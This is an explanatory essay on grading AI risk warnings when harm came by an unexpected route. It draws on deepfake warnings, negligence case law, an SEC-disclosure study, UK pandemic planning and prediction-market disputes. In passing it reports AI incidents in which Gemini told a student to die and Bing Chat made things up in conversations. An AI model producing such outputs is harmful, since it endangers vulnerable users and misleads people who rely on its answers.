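# Grading past AI risk warnings when the harm came by an unpredicted route

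## What a risk warning says and what grading it involves

A risk warning is a public claim that a technology will or may cause some stated harm. Grading one means comparing the claim with later events and deciding how well it held up. This is easy enough when the harm occurs as described or never occurs. Some warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) fall awkwardly in between, because people do cause harm with the technology, but the perpetrators, means and victims differ from those in the warning.

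Deepfakes are a good example. These are images, recordings or videos, made with machine-learning software, that show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. In January 2019 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, told a Senate committee in its *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* that foreign adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. Senator Marco Rubio warned that if television viewers saw a convincing fake the night before a vote, "it could influence the outcome of your race," according to The Daily Signal's *‘Deep Fake’ Technology Is a Threat to National Security*.

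By late 2026 a different use of deepfakes, intimate-image abuse, had affected a great many people. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the US, led by Australia's RMIT University. It found that 7% had, since turning 18, had someone use AI to make an intimate image of them without consent, share one, or threaten to. This kind of abuse doesn't require an intelligence service. For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), investigators set up app-store accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and found 135 "nudify" apps available to him, with 5.5 billion downloads in total. The headline verdict of CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) was that neither AI ads nor foreign meddling had obviously affected the November 2026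 US midterms.

Whether the people who warned about deepfakes were right depends on which of their sentences one grades and what the grade is for.

### The parts of a warning

A complete warning would have seven parts. The first is the harm class, which is the general kind of harm, such as fraud or election interference. The next three make up the route, or how the harm comes about: the modality (the medium or type of system, such as text or video), the actor (whoever causes the harm) and the mechanism (the causal process that produces it). The fifth is severity, which is how bad or widespread the harm will be. The last two are a date and a probability.

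The table breaks down ODNI's sentence, Rubio's remark, and a forecast by Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert then at Dartmouth College. Farid gave the forecast before the 2018 midterms for AP's *Fears Grow Over Deceptive ‘Deepfake’ Videos Made To Sway Elections*.

| Part | ODNI | Rubio, in The Daily Signal | Farid, in AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm class | Foreign influence on the US and its allies | Election interference | Fakes in election season; doubt about what is real |
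| Modality | Image, audio and video | Video | Video |
| Actor | Adversaries and strategic competitors | Nations hostile to the US | Potentially any "average person" |
| Mechanism | Convincing fakes reinforce influence campaigns | Most viewers believe a fake shown just before a vote | People cannot tell real footage from fake |
| Severity | None | Enough to affect the result of a race | A global "impact," otherwise unspecified |
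| Date | None | None | The 2018 midterms and the 2020 election |
| Probability | "Probably" | "Could" | "I expect" |

None of the three has all seven parts, and severity is the least well specified. ODNI's analysts predicted an attempt, so one clumsy clip from one hostile service would fulfill their prediction even if no voter saw it. Rubio described consequences, but only conditionally. Newer warnings have similar gaps. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) has a date in its headline, the 2026 midterms, but "could be" gives no probability, and "one of the biggest threats" sets no threshold a grader could check afterwards.

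Three quotations and a headline are too few to establish what most warnings leave out, but researchers who have reviewed the literature on AI risk report similar gaps. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the literature doesn't address who is affected and how the harm arises. To fill these gaps, the researchers coded 499 publicly reported incidents by the type of output, the harm, the people harmed, and the "failure mode," their term for what went wrong in the system or its use. The most common failure mode was malicious use, with 198 cases. Those that caused political or economic harm largely involved deepfakes that spread false stories about politicians, groups of voters or current events, and those that caused psychological harm largely involved pornography made of people without their knowledge.

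Those two groups of incidents involve the same technology and the same kind of misuse, but different harms and victims. A warning that "bad actors will misuse deepfakes" therefore fits both equally well and can hardly turn out wrong. The table has no separate line for victims. It is simplest to treat them as part of the harm class, since abusing a classmate and deceiving an electorate are different harms even when the software is the same. Li and colleagues caution that the press may over-report sensational cases such as deepfake impersonation, so their counts can't show which use of deepfakes is more common.

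### Probabilities, forecast questions and calibration

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, usually as a percentage. Most warnings use a word instead of a number, and some words convey a probability much better than others. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a paper on the CIA's website, gives the results of a questionnaire completed by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. It reports satisfactory agreement on the meaning of "likely" and "probable," but not on "possible" or "might." The policy officers also consistently assigned lower probabilities to the phrases than the analysts did, which is a concern because analysts write the warnings and policy officers act on them.

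US intelligence agencies now have a fixed scale for probability words, and under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), "probably" means 55–80%. The 2019 deepfake sentence is therefore a probability forecast, though a wide one. The scale has no entry for "may" or "could." In the next paragraph of the ODNI assessment, the analysts wrote that adversaries "may seek" to tamper directly with election systems, such as voter registration. That sentence gives no probability, so nobody can say how surprised its writers would have been by either outcome.

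A forecast question makes a claim checkable by naming an event, a deadline and rules, set in advance, for what will count as yes. "Will deepfakes threaten democracy?" is too vague to qualify. "Will the US government publicly attribute a faked video of a candidate to a foreign state before election day 2020?" comes closer, though it asks about something narrower than most people who worried about deepfakes had in mind.

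A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. If ODNI's analysts made a hundred judgments with the word "probably," between 55 and 80 should come true, and 95 would mean they had been too timid. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single event forecast at 70% may or may not happen whether the forecaster's calibration is excellent or terrible. This makes it harder to grade AI warnings, because few people have issued enough of them with numbers for anyone to check their calibration.

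Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful either. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a meteorologists' guide, has an invented year in which rain falls on 105 of 365 days. A forecaster who announced a 29% chance of rain every morning of that year would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The guide calls the missing quality sharpness, the tendency to forecast extreme values. A warning that AI will cause some kind of harm somewhere has the same defect as the 29% forecast.

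### What did the warning claim, did it happen, and how good was the number?

Grading a risk warning involves three separate steps, which people tend to do all at once. The grader decides what the warning claimed, decides whether that happened (forecasters call this resolution), and then scores the warning's probability against the outcome.

Most problems in grading start with how the grader interprets the warning. Many people remember experts saying that foreign deepfakes would swing elections. ODNI's analysts didn't write that, and Rubio said only that a well-timed fake could, so a grader who starts from the popular version is grading a stronger claim than either made. A grader can also interpret the warnings too broadly, by reading "deepfakes will hurt people" into sentences about hostile states and then counting the RMIT survey's findings as a success for the warnings. It is hard to decide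 how broadly the harm can fairly be described, but a grader can at least decide before looking at the results.

Missing parts make a warning harder to grade, because the grader has to supply them. ODNI's sentence has no date. According to The Fulcrum, US officials declassified reports around the 2024 election about foreign influence operations that were already experimenting with this sort of technology. If the warning has no deadline, those reports suggest it came true. If the deadline is the 2020 election, which the same ODNI assessment named as an opportunity for US adversaries, they don't settle the question. The grader's choice of deadline may well determine the result.

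Resolving a rain forecast is nearly plain fact-checking. Rain gauges have errors, as the JWGFVR guide notes, but meteorologists can mostly ignore them because they are small next to the errors in the forecasts. AI warnings are harder to resolve. People who run covert campaigns try to hide who they are, and the ODNI analysts warned that widely available hacking tools were raising the risk of blaming the wrong party. Sexual deepfakes are also hard to count. In The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026), Nicola Henry, who led the RMIT study with financial support from Google, said that the true scale may be greater than the survey found because some people never learn that such images of them exist. Some claims can't be resolved at all. If nobody ever airs a convincing fake of a candidate the night before a vote, Rubio's conditional warning remains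 untested and should be graded neither right nor wrong.

The last step is scoring, which combines a probability and an outcome using one of various rules. For flat yes-or-no forecasts, the JWGFVR guide has four categories: a hit, a miss (the event happened though the forecast was no), a false alarm (it didn't happen though the forecast was yes) and a correct negative. There is no category for a near miss. Someone who had flatly predicted that foreign deepfakes would swing the 2026 midterms would, going by CNA's headline, have a false alarm. If that person had never mentioned sexual deepfakes, the spread of those wouldn't affect the score. Many people will find this too harsh, and they may be right, but any softening should be an explicit choice about scoring, not a generous reading of what the person said.

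### What the grade is for

People also grade warnings for different reasons, and a warning can do well for one and badly for another. Glahn (2004) credits Brier and Allen (1951) with three reasons for checking weather forecasts: economic, administrative and scientific. Training slides from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, give the same list. EUMeTrain's *WHY Verify?* advises stating the purpose in advance, because it determines which methods are appropriate. For AI warnings, the purposes that matter are judging the forecaster, judging the theory behind the warning, and deciding which precautions to take. These correspond only loosely to the three reasons for checking weather forecasts.

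Judging a forecaster means deciding how much to trust that person's next probability, based on the claim as made and the rest of the track record. ODNI's sentence does reasonably well by this standard. It was modest and gave a usable probability, and something like what it described seems to have happened, though it gave no date. It was also less perceptive than some other warnings of the time. FPRI's *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Manipulated Media and Deepfakes* (2019) pointed out that public discussion had focused on foreign adversaries, when the greatest threat might come "not from abroad, but from home." It deserves some credit for expecting a domestic actor, but not too much, because the culprits it listed were oligarchs, multinational corporations, political action groups, public relations firms and activists, all very different from teenagers with a nudify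 app.

Judging the theory is different because a theory has several steps, and an outcome may be evidence about only one of them. The reasoning behind the election warnings was roughly that convincing fakes would become cheap to produce, hostile states would want them, voters would believe them, and votes would change. The spread of sexual deepfakes is decent evidence for the first step but close to none for the other three. In particular, it doesn't show that people believe what they see, since a fake nude can humiliate its subject or be used as a threat even when every viewer knows it is fake.

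That difference in mechanism matters again for precautions. The JWGFVR guide describes a forecast that is both poor and useful. A weather model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region, and storms form there, but not in the spots the model picked. The forecast scores badly by most standard measures, yet a forecaster who has to warn the public may find it very valuable. Whether an AI warning can be useful in this way depends on how closely the precaution is tied to the predicted route. In October 2019 Rubio and Senator Mark Warner wrote to 11 social media companies, citing foreign threats. They wanted industry standards for, among other things, removing synthetic content (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rubio Express Concern over Growing Threat Posed by Deepfakes*, 2019). A removal process that worked would help a schoolgirl about as much as a senator. AP reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's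 research agency, was spending four years on tools to detect fakes. Those tools are most useful where the harm depends on somebody being fooled, so they would probably help the schoolgirl less.

The wish to encourage precautions can also lead forecasters to overstate probabilities. The JWGFVR guide says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when missing it would have very serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as the example. Many people who warn about AI would recognize this reasoning. But Allan Murphy, whose account of good forecasting the guide follows, considered it a separate virtue for a forecast to match what the forecaster believes, and someone who believes 20% but announces 60% gives that up. The forecaster can argue for the same precaution without misstating the probability by saying 20% and explaining why that is high enough to act on.

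## When a harm counts as the one that was predicted

A grader can describe any harm broadly or narrowly, and the choice often decides whether the harm matches a warning. If a grader reads the 2019 election warnings as "deepfakes will hurt people," sexual deepfakes count in their favor. Under the still broader reading "AI will do harm," nearly every accident or crime involving AI fulfills the prediction. A grader who requires a faked video of a particular candidate that a particular spy agency releases the night before a vote may never find a match.

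This problem of how broadly to describe a harm matters most for near misses, which are harms in the predicted class that came about by another route. A grader has to decide how wide that class is before calling anything a near miss.

Judges have faced the same problem for more than a century in negligence law, under which people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A careless person generally owes nothing for harm that no reasonable person would have foreseen, so judges have to decide whether the harm that happened was of the same kind as the harm that was foreseeable.

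### How judges have drawn the line

In the leading case, Overseas Tankship carelessly let furnace oil escape from a ship it was responsible for, the Wagon Mound, into a bay in New South Wales. The oil reached a dock, caught fire and did great damage. It also congealed on the dock's slipways and interfered with their use, but so slightly that the owners claimed nothing for it. The trial judge found that the company could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. On appeal, the Privy Council ruled in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) that the company was therefore not liable in negligence for the fire. The test was whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen."

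Viscount Simonds, who delivered the judgment, remarked that "after the event even a fool is wise," which graders of forecasts might keep in mind. He didn't explain how broadly to define a "kind" of damage. The same spill fouled the slipways and led to the fire, and both damaged the same owner's dock, so a judge who had described the foreseeable harm as "oil damage to the dock" could easily have found for the owners.

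Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a broader view. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy exploring the site knocked a lamp down the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporized and exploded, and the boy fell in and was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim for that reason. The House of Lords allowed it because a boy who played with a lamp might well burn himself, and burns were the injury he suffered. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance." Lord Reid said that the lamp was a known source of danger which had "behaved in an unpredictable way."

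Nine months after that ruling, the Court of Appeal heard another case of unexpected burns, *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory kept baths of molten cyanide salt at 800 degrees Celsius under loose covers of asbestos cement. Someone accidentally knocked a cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the people nearby. Experiments by Imperial Chemical Industries later showed that asbestos cement gives off water at such heat, and the water turns to steam. The injured man's lawyer argued that everyone knew the liquid could splash and burn someone, and that the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. A similar argument had won for the boy in Edinburgh, but the judges rejected this one. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had called the Edinburgh explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable,"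 yet he found it "quite unrealistic" to call the eruption a variant of splashing.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile, though perhaps not impossible. Lord Pearce distinguished them mainly on the ground that people knew the lamp was dangerous but did not suspect the cover. Lord Justice Diplock separated the risk of a splash, which would travel about a foot, from the risk of an eruption, which would travel much further, and pointed out that the man was burned by the eruption, a risk nobody knew about. Both distinctions are sensible, but the molten liquid burned him, and everybody knew the liquid was dangerous. Whether his injury came from a known danger again depends on how one describes the danger, as the liquid or as the cover.

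In the last of these cases, the judges disagreed even though nobody seriously disputed the facts. The London borough of Sutton had left a rotten boat beside a block of flats for at least two years. Two boys, aged 13 and 14, decided to repair it and sail it. They propped it up with a car jack, and it fell on the older boy and paralyzed him. The council admitted negligence. The trial judge described the foreseeable harm as children meddling with the boat "at risk of some physical injury," and awarded £621,710. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *Jolley v London Borough of Sutton* (1998). Lord Woolf described the foreseeable harm more narrowly, roughly as children playing on the boat and a plank giving way. He did not think anyone could have foreseen boys working underneath it.

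In May 2000 the House of Lords reversed the result again and held the council liable, as the Law Gazette reported in *Tort*. *Occupier Liable to Child for Injuries Sustained*, in Building Law Monthly, drew the lesson, among others, that judges should look to the facts of each case and not rely too heavily on precedents that seem analogous. That may be good advice for judges, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to draw from these cases a rule about how broad a description should be.

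### Whether anything settles the right level

Some legal scholars think no rule settles how generally a court should describe a harm when deciding whether it was foreseeable. The torts scholar Clarence Morris observed that courts which describe an accident in detail call it unforeseeable, and courts which describe it in general terms call it foreseeable. He found no authoritative guide to which description a court should use. Witt and Savige recount his argument and its later versions in *Foreseeability Conventions*. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, calls the difficulty the "multiple description problem." He argues that any event has a great many true descriptions, and that whether it was foreseeable depends on which one is used, even if the word "foreseeable" is neither ambiguous nor vague, as he believes. Moore and his colleague Heidi Hurd conclude that the concept is incoherent and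 leaves judges free to decide arbitrarily.

Lawyers have tried to fix this by asking whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, trace this approach to an 1874 case about sheep. The law required shippers to keep animals in separate pens, one shipowner ignored it, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost his claim because the law was meant to prevent the spread of disease, not drowning. Graders may find this approach attractive because it relies on the reason somebody gave for worrying. But a risk can be described in as many ways as a harm can. Witt and Savige give the example of a cargo ship that broke loose on the Buffalo River in 1959, hit another ship and a drawbridge, and dammed the river, which flooded property for miles upstream. The flood falls within the risk of a badly moored ship if that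 risk is described as "property damage," but not if it is described as "collision damage."

Witt and Savige concede nearly all of this but argue that courts manage anyway by following conventions, some of which set the level of description for a whole field of law. In contract cases, judges describe the loss narrowly because the parties could have told each other about unusual risks. They also describe the harm narrowly in criminal cases, to avoid excessive punishment. When an explosion killed six workers at a chewing-gum factory, a New York court held that the particular explosion was not foreseeable enough for a criminal charge, even though the owners knew that dust in the building might explode. Witt and Savige think the same facts would have led to substantial liability in a civil suit, where judges describe accidents broadly to compensate victims and deter carelessness.

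Other conventions remove the need to ask whether the harm was of the predicted type. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, all injuries to a person's body count as one type. A careless driver who seems only to have bruised a man with heart disease may therefore have to pay for his fatal heart attack six days later. Courts treat bruises and heart attacks as the same type of harm by convention, because the results are tolerable and it avoids a great deal of argument.

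Moore anticipated this reply and thinks there are too many conventions for any of them to settle the matter. The same blaze can be described as a fire, a hot fire or a yellow fire, and two ordinary ways of classifying an accident may give opposite answers. Witt and Savige respond that judges only choose between the two or so descriptions that the opposing parties put forward. Judges make this choice with the purposes of that branch of law in mind, and it then guides later cases.

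Witt and Savige seem to have the stronger argument where courts are concerned, but their reply only partly works for graders of AI warnings. It does suggest that a level of description needn't be correct in any deep sense to be usable, so long as people fix it in advance and it suits their purpose. Prediction markets, where money depends on the wording of a question, rely on the same idea and get into similar disputes. But Witt and Savige admit that conventions are of little use when events don't fall into recurring types, and a novel harm from AI may be the first of its kind. Graders also seldom have an opponent to propose the other description.

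### Blame and accuracy

The legal analogy has a more basic limit because courts assign blame, while graders assess accuracy. Civil courts describe accidents broadly partly because someone has been hurt and someone has to bear the loss. A grader isn't deciding who compensates a victim, so has no comparable reason to be generous when a forecaster gets the route wrong. A forecaster also benefits from a broad description and is often the person offering it, whereas a defendant loses by one and will pay lawyers to argue for a narrower description.

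Courts also ask what a reasonable person should have foreseen, whether or not the defendant thought of it. This standard would be far too lenient for grading forecasters, because they would get credit for any obvious danger they forgot to mention. A foreseeable harm can also be unlikely. According to a summary of the Lords' ruling on the boat, *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, the injury was foreseeable though "not particularly likely." If a forecaster had given that injury an 80% chance, a grader would want to know how likely it really was.

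The law also treats severity differently from how a grader should. Lord Reid held in *Hughes* that a careless person must pay for harm much greater than anyone expected, provided it is the same kind of harm. That is fair to the victim, but the expected severity is part of what a risk warning claims. Someone who predicts a few hundred deaths when a hundred thousand occur has made a serious error, even if the cause was exactly as described.

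### What happens when the categories change

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used securities filings to measure how much the level of description matters for AI harms. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and many now include risks from AI. These passages are warnings of a sort, although companies write them for investors rather than for the people who might get hurt.

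The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used AI models to sort both into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that combines many earlier lists of AI risks. A human coder checked samples and largely agreed with the sorting. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers counted a match when a filing named the incident's risk type.

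Two incidents from November 2024 show how this worked. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed the type of risk involved in the chatbot incident in its filings both before and after it happened, but did not disclose the type involved in the search incident in either filing.

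Of the incidents, 845 belonged to a type that a company involved had disclosed both before and after the incident. Another 99 belonged to a type disclosed only afterwards, and seven to a type disclosed only before. The remaining 950, or half, belonged to a type that the companies disclosed at neither point. The researchers then repeated the match at two broader levels, first using the repository's seven risk domains and then counting a disclosure of any AI harm as a match. The table gives the share of incidents with no matching disclosure before or after.

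| Level of description | All incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 risk domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

A system failure occurs when an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. Social system harms, of which there were 169, damage the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

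Moving from 24 types to seven domains appears to make little difference in the column for all incidents, but it makes a large difference for social system harms. The share of those with no warning fell from 98% to 58%, although the companies' filings and the incidents were the same. The share fell because each domain groups a social system harm with something that companies do mention. Harm to the information ecosystem shares a domain with false or misleading information, so a filing that warns of a chatbot's wrong answers counts as a warning about harm to society's whole supply of information. Disinformation shares a domain with cyberattacks and fraud.

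The figure for system failures did not change. A broader description therefore makes grading more lenient only for harms that share a category with a popular warning. A grader who checked only the overall match rate would see a modest change and could easily miss that one class of harm had gone from almost never disclosed to disclosed about two times in five.

At the broadest level, the exercise stops measuring foresight, because every company that had disclosed any AI harm got credit for whatever went wrong. The 26% of incidents that got no credit were at companies whose filings disclosed no AI harm, before or after the incident.

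Even these figures make the filings look more predictive than they were, because they count disclosures made only after the incident. A stricter measure, calculated from the study's counts, is the share of incidents with no matching disclosure in force when they began. That share is 55% when harms are matched by 24 types, 47% when they are matched by seven domains, and 29% when a disclosure of any AI harm counts as a match.

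The researchers also checked whether the matches were real. They had two AI models separately compare 94 incidents from the group disclosed both before and after with the passages that were supposed to cover them. Each model judged that the passage described the harm that occurred in 89 cases. But one model classed 43 of the passages as general, and the other 38, meaning they described the harm only for the company's AI as a whole or for some other system. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" was matched to an incident in which Bing Chat made things up during long conversations. Tesla's passages were much more specific. Its filings describe crashes in its cars, and one of the incidents was a Model X on Autopilot hitting five police officers. By one model's count, only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents had a passage that specific.

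Nearly half of the matches therefore rest on sentences that would fit many kinds of software trouble. Allmendinger and colleagues defend the 24 types by arguing that finer categories would require detail that filings don't contain, while coarser ones would merge harms that companies treat differently. This is reasonable for learning whether a company acknowledged a kind of harm, but it is too lenient for judging foresight, because "AI algorithms may be flawed" is about as informative as forecasting a 29% chance of rain every morning.

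The filings also can't show which harms companies failed to foresee. A company may expect a harm and leave it out because it would cost investors nothing. The researchers think this probably explains why companies disclosed so few social system harms beforehand, though they had data only on disclosures, not costs. Chance doesn't explain the low rate, because when they shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 29% of social system harms came out as disclosed beforehand, compared with 1% in the actual data.

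### Planning for influenza and getting a coronavirus

British pandemic planning is a good test case from outside AI, because officials wrote down what they expected and a public inquiry later compared it with what happened. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (July 2024), that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." Officials had long ranked an influenza pandemic among the gravest risks, and the government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza. The 2020 pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

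The planners did well at a broad level of description. They had said that a new respiratory virus might spread around the world, kill a great many people and strain hospitals, and one did. They were wrong about which virus it would be. The word "pandemic" doesn't settle which level of description is fair to grade them on, but two details of the planning help to decide.

One is what the planners meant to do. The 2011 strategy rested on the view that nobody could halt a new influenza virus and that trying would waste public health resources, so officials planned mainly to cope with the sick and the dead. When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy, and it had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand enough quickly. The difference between the viruses therefore mattered a great deal to the people who had to act on the warning.

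Officials also had a separate forecast for this route. In their risk assessments, they listed emerging infectious diseases separately from pandemic influenza and expected an outbreak of one to kill at most a few hundred people in the UK. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. A grader who counts the coronavirus as a success for the influenza entry should also count it as a very bad failure for the other. Forecasters who split a harm class into routes, and say what they expect from each, have chosen their own level of description, and it seems fair to grade them at that level.

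### Tests for "same harm"

When a warning is less clear about the level of description, the simplest test is whether the victims and the injury match those predicted. The Edinburgh boy's case passes, since the foreseeable harm was a child with burns. Covid-19 also passes. Sexual deepfakes don't match the election warnings on either count. An outsider can apply this test without knowing what the forecaster was thinking, which is a large advantage. But the grader still has to choose a level of description, because "some physical injury" and "injury from a rotten plank" both describe an injury. The test also gives full credit to a forecaster who was right about the victims by luck.

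A grader can instead ask whether the same precautions would have helped. Someone posted at the manhole would have saved the boy from both an ordinary lamp fire and the explosion. A rule to stand two feet from the bath would have protected the factory workers from splashes but not from the eruption. Covid-19 mostly fails this test, given what happened to the 2011 strategy.

The precautions have to be fairly specific, though, or the test is far too easy to pass. Separate pens might well have kept the sheep on board, although the law had nothing to do with storms. Hurd and Moore cite a textbook example in which someone hands a child a loaded revolver. The child drops it, and it crushes one bystander's foot and goes off, shooting another. Keeping the gun would have prevented both injuries, but only the risk of a shooting made it careless to hand over the gun. Similarly, someone who wants all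 AI development to stop could claim every AI harm as a successful prediction, because stopping would have prevented it.

The revolver example suggests a test based on theory, in which the grader asks whether the reasoning behind the warning would also have led someone to expect the harm that occurred. People keep loaded guns away from children because guns can go off, which is no particular reason to expect a crushed foot. The eruption in *Doughty* also fails the test, because nothing people knew about splashing suggested that the cover would release steam. Covid-19 does well if the theory was that new animal viruses will sometimes spread among people who have no immunity, and badly if it was specifically about how influenza behaves. This is probably the most informative of the tests and also the easiest to abuse, because most people who issue warnings state only part of their theory, and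 an ingenious grader can nearly always extend it afterwards to cover whatever happened.

Graders should choose the test that fits the purpose of the grade. The test of victims and injuries is for judging the forecaster, the test of precautions is for deciding what to prepare for, and the test of theory is for judging the reasoning. Graders should name the test before they look at the outcome. If they apply more than one and the results conflict, they should publish both. The influenza planners were right about who would suffer but wrong about what would help, and a single grade for the pandemic forecast would hide one of those facts.

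## How resolution criteria treat an unexpected route

Anyone who writes a forecast question has to decide before the event how specifically to describe it, in wording that strangers can apply afterwards. Suppose a British official had asked in 2019 whether a new respiratory virus would kill 100,000 people in the UK within five years. The answer would have been yes, but the same question about a new influenza virus would have resolved as no.

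Resolution criteria, the rules for settling a forecasting question, should specify an event, a deadline, a source of evidence and a judge. The judge normally answers yes or no. On some platforms, the judge can also void the question, as though nobody had made a forecast, or settle it at a fraction between 0 (no) and 1 (yes).

An outcome-defined question resolves yes if harm reaches some level, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A route-defined question also requires the harm to come about in a particular way, for example that a state caused it with AI. Outcome-defined questions are easier to resolve, but they may reveal little about AI. "Will a million Americans lose power for a day?" will often resolve yes because of a storm. "Will a state use AI to black out a million American homes?" excludes storms, but it also excludes blackouts caused by criminals or by an AI agent that the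 power company itself installed. A forecaster who correctly predicts the blackout can still be marked wrong if any other condition in the question isn't met.

### The raid that didn't count as an invasion

Two disputes over such wording arose in early 2026 on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that normally pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 28 cents therefore implies a probability of about 28%.

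In January, US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, in a raid that killed 75 people, according to Quartz. Traders on Polymarket had wagered more than $10.5 million on whether the US would invade Venezuela, most of it with a January 31 deadline. Polymarket ruled that the raid was not an invasion because its contract covered only "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela." President Trump had said the US would "run" the country, but the company held that this remark did not by itself turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. One trader complained that Polymarket was redefining words "at will," and the contract's price fell below 5 cents.

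The January contract settled at zero, and the ruling was defensible. SAN's *What's an invasion?* contrasted it with Merriam-Webster's definition, an "incursion of an army for conquest or plunder," but that definition, like the ruling, depends on the army's purpose. The weakness was in the contract. In the copy of the rules on Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, the drafters specified that any disputed land belonged to whoever controlled it at noon on September 6, 2025, but they gave no comparable guidance on how to judge an offensive's intent.

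After the same raid, Polymarket paid out in full on a separate contract on whether Maduro would be out of power by the end of January. Fortune (2026) reported that one user with a week-old account made more than $400,000 on it. The contract was defined by the outcome, so nobody had to decide what the raid was for.

A requirement of intent would cause similar trouble in an AI forecast. Suppose the question is whether a state will use AI in an attack intended to disable a power grid. A state's spy agency sends an AI agent into a utility's network to steal files, the agent damages a control system, and a city loses power. On a strict reading the answer is no, and a forecaster who gave the attack a 40% chance gets the same score as if there had been no blackout. The judge can't reach even that answer without evidence of what the agency intended.

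### The market that excluded death

On January 8, 2026, Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, opened a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" According to the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), the summary on the market's page was that it would resolve to yes if Iran's leader left office before March 1. Under an exception in the full rules, if the leader left "solely because they have died," Kalshi would settle the market at the last price before the death. If Kalshi thought that price unfair, its Outcome Review Committee would choose another value.

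On February 28, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei. *Kalshi’s Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that trading went on through the morning, and that Kalshi announced it would settle at the last price before "confirmed reports" of the death. Nobody had yet confirmed the reports, so traders could push up the settlement price by buying on rumors. Kalshi advertised that the odds had reached 68%. It then issued a second clarification, that the price before the death itself would count, and finally settled at the price just before the strikes began, a little under 2 cents. It refunded fees and reimbursed people who had bought later, which its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said cost $2.2 million.

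The complaint puts the market's total trading volume at about $54 million. One of the plaintiffs, Adam Risch, paid about $35, fees included, for 329 "yes" contracts at 10 cents each. They would have paid $329 if the market had resolved to "yes", but at the settlement price they were worth less than $7, before any refund. The plaintiffs argue that Kalshi did not adequately disclose the exception and that death was the most likely way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. Mansour replied that the exception had been in the published rules from the start. The suit was still pending in late August, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker*, and so was a second one. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026), from that second suit, proposes a class that includes people who bought "no."

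Polymarket's version had no exception for death. Traders had put more than $115 million into it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). The rules relied on "a consensus of credible reporting," but traders still disagreed about whether the reports published by the February 28 deadline amounted to one. Polymarket eventually settled the contract as yes. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes two more versions, on the platforms PredictIt and Gemini, which caused much less trouble.

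| Event | Question | Key wording | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of Maduro | Polymarket: US invasion by January 31? | Offensive "intended to establish control" | No |
| Capture of Maduro | Polymarket: Maduro out by January 31? | Out of power by the deadline | Yes |
| Killing of Khamenei | Kalshi: out before March 1? | Exception if he leaves "solely" because he died | Just under 2 cents on the dollar |
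| Killing of Khamenei | Polymarket: out by February 28? | "Ceases to be" in office | Yes, after a dispute |
| Killing of Khamenei | PredictIt: out by May 1? | "Resign from, be removed from, leave, or otherwise vacate" | Yes |
| Killing of Khamenei | Gemini: in office through March 31? | Remains Supreme Leader | No |

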